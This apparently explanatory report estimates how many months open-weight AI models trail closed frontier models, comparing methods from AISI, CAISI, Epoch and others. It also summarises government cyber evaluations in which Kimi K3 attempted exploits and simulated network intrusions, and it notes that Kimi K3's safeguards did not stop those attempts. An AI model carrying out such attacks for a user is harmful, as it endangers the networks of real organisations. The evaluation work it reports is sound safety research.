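For its December 2025 estimates, AISI took each closed model at the frontier, found the first open model to equal or beat its score, and counted the months between the two releases. The gap was four months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines tests of mathematics, programming, reasoning and languages. On METR's 50% time horizon, it was eight months, which AISI called an upper bound. AISI did not explain why, but METR doesn't test every model, so an open model it never measured might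 have caught up sooner.

Most estimates from 2026 work in the other direction, starting with a new open model and looking back for the closed model that performed about as well. The direction can change the measured lag a great deal. Epoch AI found in 2024 that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4, according to TIME's *The Gap Between Open and Closed AI Models Might Be Shrinking*. Sebastian Raschka, a research engineer, looks back from the day the weights appear and gives the same model a lag of only 71 days, in a tracker described by HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*.

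The two used different tests, which may explain part of the difference. Raschka's tracker also starts in May 2024, about 71 days before Llama came out, so it may leave out the older closed models that Llama had caught up with.

The table gives backward-looking estimates for four open models. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reports CAISI's result for DeepSeek. The GLM-5.3 estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses a cyber version of Epoch's capabilities index.

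| Open model | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | CAISI, five fields | 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | AISI, The Last Ones | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, narrow cyber tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | AISI, The Last Ones | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Epoch, cyber index | 6–7 months |
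| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka, general index | 64 days |

A single model's lag varies by several months from test to test. AISI's headline estimate of four to seven months combines GLM-5.2's lag on short tasks with its lag on simulated networks, so the range is not a margin of error. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it has so few networks. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier, so DeepSeek's lag on that test is above the headline range.

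AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and concluded from only two newer models that the gap had narrowed. This finding does not show how quickly open models will match the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

### The Kimi K3 assessment

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before Moonshot published the weights. The Decoder reported that the model had scored close to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on popular benchmarks. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found a much wider gap.

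The two tests were ExploitBench and The Last Ones. ExploitBench is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. It measures how far a model gets between triggering a flaw and running its own code on the target. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%.

| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
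| ExploitBench flaws fully exploited, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access.

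The length of the lag depends on the measure. Mythos Preview was the first closed model to complete the range, in April, so Kimi K3 was about three months behind if one success is enough. Kimi K3 had not caught up on full exploits in ExploitBench, and that lag was still growing. The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a combined scale of cyber ability, but the placement has a wide margin of error because it depends on ExploitBench alone.

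The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for these tests, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The comparison is a fair measure of ability, but it overstates how much more useful closed models would be to an attacker, who would first have to get past their safeguards.

AISI planned a fuller test of Kimi K3 after the weights came out, but does not seem to have published it. CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September. According to Fasano and colleagues, CAISI found GLM-5.3 to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

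### What distorts a lag

Tuning to well-known benchmarks can make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. AISI suggested this as one reason why it measured a lag of four months on the general index but eight on METR's tasks. CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4-Pro also suggest this effect. DeepSeek presented the model as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI found it closer to the older GPT-5 in everything except mathematics. AISI's other explanation was that open models struggle more with long tasks. Its cyber results support this, since both open models trailed further on The Last Ones than on short tasks. Neither test is a mainstream benchmark, so tuning is a less likely explanation for that difference.

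Another problem with forward counting is that it can understate the lag by leaving out closed models that no open model has matched yet. Suppose companies release closed models in January, March and May, and open models match the first two after four months each. In December, the average lag for the matched models is four months, even though the third has already gone unmatched for seven.

*Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) puts the average lag between January and May 2026 at four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). But at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, 8 points take about seven months. Epoch AI also compares the 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out about eight months apart. A sudden jump by closed models may explain the mismatch, because it widens the gap in points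 immediately but lengthens the lag in months only once open models have failed to match it for a while.

Backward counting is also biased, because it usually measures the lag on the day an open model comes out, when the lag is shortest. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published the weights. By 3 December no open model had overtaken it on Raschka's index, and the lag had grown to 93 days.

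Release dates can also mislead, because companies may finish a model long before they release it. Anthropic, for example, has delayed the general release of some frontier models, so its best public model understates its lead. Open developers often announce a model before publishing its weights, with a planned delay of 11 days for Kimi K3. According to @IT, the research firm RedMonk found that such delays are getting longer, increasingly for commercial reasons. For questions about safeguards, it is better to measure the lag to the day the weights are published, because the developer can still control access until then.

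### From months to task length

A lag in months can be converted into a difference in time horizon if the doubling time is known:

closed horizon / open horizon = 2^(lag / doubling time)

The 80% horizon on AISI's narrow cyber tasks doubled every 4.7 months between late 2024 and February 2026. At that rate, the best closed model's horizon would be 1.8 times as long as the open model's if the lag is four months, and 2.8 times as long if it is seven. If the closed model's horizon were two hours, the open model's would be 67 minutes with the four-month lag and 43 minutes with the seven-month lag. The conversion is rough, partly because the seven-month lag comes from simulated networks, not the tasks used to measure the doubling time.

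| Doubling time | Ratio at a 4-month lag | Ratio at a 7-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 4.7 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 months (hypothetical) | 2.5 | 5.0 |

A shorter lag doesn't necessarily mean that open models have come closer in ability. If the lag fell from seven months to four while the doubling time fell from 4.7 months to three, the ratio of frontier to open-model capability would only fall from 2.8 to 2.5.

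It is also unclear whether the lag is still shrinking. Epoch put it at about a year in 2024, three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, although the first estimate used a different method. CAISI thought in 2026 that Chinese models were falling further behind, while the Artificial Analysis index showed a fairly steady gap.

Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, found that they trailed closed models by 4.4 months on METR's 50% time horizons in data up to September 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, Mozilla calculated that these horizons double every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open models would overtake closed ones in roughly a year. But METR's doubling time for frontier models released since 2023 is 4.3 months, so Mozilla's fit may understate how fast closed frontier models are improving.

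For defenders, the lag in months matters more than the ratio, because repairing and replacing systems takes time however capable the models are. AISI reports that two closed models have solved Zero Energy, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November 2026. If open models trail it by four to seven months, they will reach its level between March and June 2027, which fits the NCSC's expectation of a similar level during 2027.
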